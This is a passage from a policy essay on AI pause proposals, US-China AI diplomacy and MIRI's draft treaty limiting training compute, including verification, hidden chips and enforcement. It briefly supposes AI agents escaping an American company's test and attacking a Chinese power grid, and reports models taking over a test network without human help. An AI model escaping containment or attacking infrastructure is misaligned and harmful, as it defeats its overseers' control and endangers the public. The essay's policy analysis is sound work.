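The comparison shows that the government's budget has not caught up with what many experts say they believe, but not that the money is in the wrong place. Readers of the draft objected that budgets should depend on how much danger the next dollar removes, not on risk alone. If $1 billion of safety research reduced the risk of catastrophe as much as $80 billion of weapons did, the research would be 80 times better value, whatever the total budgets were. If nobody knew how to spend the $1 billion usefully, it would be worth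 very little. One reader replied that work on better tests and tools for understanding models could easily make good use of $1 billion, which is plausible.

The draft also doesn't address whether military spending causes AI risk. Most of the $800 billion pays for soldiers, ships, fuel and other things that have little to do with AI. Paul Scharre estimates that the military spends roughly $10 billion on AI, about 100 times the draft's figure for safety. The four big technology companies plan to invest around $730 billion this year, or 7,300 times that figure. This ratio is almost as large as the one for the whole military budget, and company investment does far more to build frontier models. The draft's safety figure is also out of date and omits much of what companies themselves spend on safety. The comparison is a good argument for funding more safety research, but it doesn't support a smaller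 military budget, and the author doesn't ask for one.

### Would a pause push the work into secret programmes?

PauseAI accepts that a ban could drive development underground, and that a rogue state might then reach superintelligence first. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI risk, feared that an American military or intelligence agency would secretly break any pause, even one that Congress had approved.

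A pause that applied only to companies would make it easier for a government to train frontier AI itself. Engineers would lose their frontier work, and the processors they had used for training would become available. A government could hire the engineers and rent the processors, or perhaps take the processors under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure is modest compared with commercial investment, but if companies had stopped, it could pay for the largest AI training programme in the world.

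A low limit on training would also be hard to enforce. An Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. About 3,000 of them would reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. At around $30,000 each, they would cost $90 million, roughly the price of a fighter jet, and they would fit easily into a secret data centre.

A run that small might not produce a model better than today's. A run 100 times larger would need about 300,000 of the same chips to finish in the same time. They would use about 400 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city, and would be much harder to hide. Better chips and algorithms will reduce the number of chips and the power needed, so cheating would become harder to detect over time. To catch it, PauseAI proposes tracking chip sales, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring electricity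 use and rewarding whistleblowers. These methods could work against a military programme only if inspectors were allowed into military sites or had counted the chips before the military got them.

Supporters also say that critics attack a proposal hardly anyone makes. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that PauseAI mainly wants a treaty that China would also sign, and that people could keep using existing models while training stopped. This answers the complaint that China would race ahead, but it doesn't show that either China or the United States would sign.

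In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviewed two sceptics, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and have talked to experienced arms control negotiators. They consider a treaty unrealistic because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. They expect governments to act only after a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. Even then, they say, nobody has the technology to confirm that China has stopped.

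The Senate is less of an obstacle to an international pause than some suggest. In 1972 the United States accepted limits on its long-range missiles through an agreement that both houses of Congress approved by ordinary majorities, instead of the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires. Verification is the harder problem. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) collects methods from the academic literature and describes a scenario in which the two countries combine them after a serious accident. Governments would need to develop and test those methods beforehand, which is a good reason to fund that work now, whether or not anyone agrees to a pause.

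On balance, the objection is strong against a company-only pause that lasts for years, but weaker against one of a few months, because an army would need longer than that to build a frontier programme. A secret programme would probably move more slowly than today's commercial race, since it would have fewer researchers and no customers to pay for it. But it would not face the outside evaluators, lawsuits and press coverage that make companies more careful. A long pause that exempted armed forces could therefore delay a catastrophe and still leave the technology with the developers outsiders can check least.

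### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't affect the training of models.

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei published his plan. The main public result for AI safety was a hotline for reporting incidents. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the White House's promise to encourage further cooperation. Neither government agreed to slow down, limit training or let the other inspect its data centres. Amodei told CBS News that he thought the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, but they have not done so.

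The hotline could still prevent a war. If agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might mistake the attack for a military operation, and American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. The call would help only if someone answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The American officials might also not know whether the agents came from a company or from a secret US government programme.

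## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence, and how it treats armed forces

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a complete draft treaty to prevent this, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting compute for governments as well as companies. If this worked, nobody would have to decide whether an AI system is military before restricting it.

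### Limits on training, chips and research

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. They would be the first two members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under the council would organise the monitoring. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the number of computing operations.

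| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²², but below the bans | Legal if inspectors approve it first |
| New model, above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

For a run that needs approval, a developer would report all its code and data, use only training methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors in the building.

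Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, countries would have to put every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a registered data centre. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Such tracking is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need.

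Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models. To make sure they weren't training new ones, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not reliably check.

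The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. If such research continued, a fixed limit on training compute would allow stronger models every year, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips and eventually worry about home computers.

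### What armed forces could still do

Each country would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop everyone on its territory from building it. The training limits would also apply to governments, and unlike the EU AI Act, the draft has no exemption for defence or national security. A defence ministry that secretly exceeded the limits could not excuse itself by claiming a harmless purpose, because the treaty would treat any such training run as an attempt to build superintelligence. The 1946 plan would similarly have treated any national uranium mine as a violation.

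Armed forces would still keep most of the AI they have now. The draft does not ban autonomous weapons or keep AI out of nuclear command. An army could run its existing models, connect them to weapons and train small new ones without telling anyone. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, for example, usually takes far fewer than 10²² operations to train. The restriction on designing better AI chips is the rule most likely to affect ordinary weapons, because it would cover processors for drones as well as for data centres.

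Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. But this promise is an optional step towards the treaty, which contains no such rule.

### Inspecting a secret site

Armed forces would have to register their large AI data centres like everyone else. At sensitive sites, the technical body could rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. For instance, electricity use and network traffic can provide some evidence that chips are training a large model without revealing what an intelligence agency is analysing.

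The equipment for doing this reliably does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report on their own use and resist tampering by a competent government. Until then, they expect that either inspectors would need continuous access or owners would have to switch the chips off. Lighter checks at military sites would therefore probably be too weak to reassure a rival during the first few years.

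If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The accused government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors.

The council has to agree unanimously, which is a weakness because the United States could veto an inspection of an American base and China could veto one of a Chinese base, and their secret programmes would matter most. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version published to accompany a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. The council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Majority voting would be better for catching cheats,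 but it would make the United States and China less likely to sign the treaty.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on each side's spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum in other member countries. They accept that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside military facilities. They also suggest placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell from banned research. If a weapons laboratory were one of them, it might have to admit an auditor from the rival country, which neither army seems likely to accept.

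### A defence ministry with two projects

Suppose the defence ministry of a member country wants one model for logistics and another for cyber operations.

For logistics, the ministry takes an existing open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on a billion tokens of supply records. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 4% of the level at which the ministry would need approval. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could finish in about seven hours, so the ministry would not need a registered data centre for the training. It would probably need one later to run the model for thousands of officers, but the treaty would allow that use.

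For cyber operations, the ministry first plans a new general-purpose model that would take 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The treaty bans the model because that is 50 times the limit.

The ministry then cuts the plan to 5 × 10²³ operations, which is legal with approval, but American and Chinese inspectors now have to see the training data, including the ministry's list of unrepaired flaws in foreign computer systems. Few defence ministries would accept this, because inspectors would remember what they had read even though they could not take the data away, and the technical body would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing.

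So the ministry trains the old 70-billion-parameter model further, on 20 billion tokens of hacking exercises. This takes 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, or six days on 16 H100s, and the ministry does not have to tell anyone. The treaty would stop it from building a new frontier model for hacking but not from improving an old one. The danger would depend on how capable the old model was and how much the extra training added.

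### Kaplan's figures and the training limits

Extra training can make a model much more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

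*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives one of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning towards its limits, so it would be harder to evade than a limit on loss. These figures do not show how much compute the extra training took, so it is unclear whether an improvement that large would fit under 10²³ operations. The limits also apply to each run, so negotiators would need a clear rule for adding up successive runs.

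Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

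The disclosure is a bigger problem for laws that start at 10²⁶ operations than for MIRI's draft. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that such a threshold could miss capable models if used alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's limit is ten times lower still, so a Claude model would be legal under it only if Anthropic had trained it with fewer than 10²⁴ operations.

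That margin would not last if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If it fell to a sixth each year, the same drop would take about two and a half years. McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress and expects AI to speed up the search for better ones, so the faster rate is plausible unless the research ban works.

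Scher and colleagues based their limits on the training methods of mid-2025, and some of the margin has already gone. About 16 months later, if training efficiency has tripled each year, 10²⁴ operations should achieve what roughly 4 × 10²⁴ did then. Training DeepSeek-R1, one of the best open-weight models of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to lower the limit to around 2 × 10²³. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

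Finished models are a bigger problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously that capable. Since then, models have taken over AISI's hardest test network without human help, and AI does a growing share of the research behind new models. Under the current draft, an army could run thousands of hacking agents in a registered data centre, and inspectors would check only that it was not training a new model. The treaty would probably need limits on use before anyone signed it, and Scher and colleagues admit that those limits would be more invasive.

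### Hidden programmes

A government could also sign the treaty and keep some chips off the register. The table shows how long different numbers of hidden H100s would take to complete a training run at the treaty's limit and one of 10²⁶ operations. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, which they call optimistic.

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | How easy they would be to find |
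|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult |

Kaplan's disclosure makes the second row worrying. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a model near the frontier, 10,000 hidden chips could train one in four months. They would use about seven megawatts, not counting cooling, or as much as 10,000 American homes. A country might be able to attribute that much power use to a large military base. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 10,000 is a tenth of the lower figure.

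Scher and colleagues reply that a secret programme leaves many traces. Chipmakers and distributors keep sales records, and even classified projects usually buy their chips through a seller that has such records. Builders, technicians and researchers would know about the site, and some of them might report it if they thought the work could kill everyone. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and other places with suspiciously high electricity use. Scher and colleagues want governments to avoid building covert data centres even before there is a treaty. The Pentagon publicly asked Congress to fund its proposed data centres, so they would not be covert, but they would be hard to inspect.

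These replies are fairly convincing against a race to superintelligence, which would probably need far more than 10,000 chips, many researchers and several years. They are less convincing against an army that only wants its own version of a model companies could already build in 2026, because the army could finish in months, hide the chips again and keep the model.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model

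MIRI's draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues credit that treaty with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but they think it would not survive even one superintelligence built too early, so by their standard the nuclear record is not good enough. If there were a 1% chance each year that some country secretly built one, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be about 26%.

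They propose stricter terms for withdrawal. A country can leave the nuclear treaty with three months' notice and keep its reactors. Under their draft, a departing country would have to give a year's notice and let other members remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. But a government determined to leave might refuse to give up its chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

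They also think cheating would be irrational, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy its builder along with everyone else. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, protects the country that has it. But this difference would deter only leaders who believe it exists. A general who expected to control the system would have at least as strong a motive to cheat as North Korea had.

The nuclear treaty also restricts armed forces less than MIRI's draft does. It lets five countries keep their weapons, and the standard inspection agreement allows other members to withdraw nuclear material from inspection to use in submarine reactors. MIRI's draft sets the same limits on AI training for every army, although the council's vetoes would give the American and Chinese armies a similar privilege in practice.

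### If a state refuses

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make that member give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacking member would have to announce its target and its reasons, stop once the threat was gone, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

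Because the council needs consensus, the United States could presumably block a finding that it had cheated if China accused it. But China would not need the council's permission to attack, and afterwards it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. Between the two strongest members, the treaty would therefore amount to deterrence by sabotage. It would at least give sabotage a clearer trigger, because an unregistered data centre is easier to recognise than an attempt at world domination.

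Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating when they may do so makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. As precedents they cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, seven years before the bombing.

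An attack on a Chinese or American military base would be far more dangerous, especially if the base housed part of a nuclear command system. A promise not to retaliate would offer little protection once missiles had been launched. Scher and colleagues accept a risk of war because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could reasonably consider enforcement more dangerous than the race.

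### Would inspectors still have to tell military from civilian AI?

For large new models, inspectors mostly would not need to tell military from civilian uses, because a hospital and an army would face the same limit. Inspections could still expose secrets to a rival, which is the other obstacle Vaynman and Volpe describe, and this problem would be worst at military sites.

Officials would again have to consider purpose when countries asked for exceptions. The technical body could allow training above the limit for activities it considered safe, and the draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But software that steers a car over rough ground could also steer an armoured vehicle. Officials would also have to decide which data centres were sensitive enough for lighter checks, and armies would claim that theirs qualified.

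Limits on compute also would not control how armed forces use a finished model. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions or stopping it from attacking power stations would require separate rules that name those military uses, and a register of chips would do little to help enforce them.
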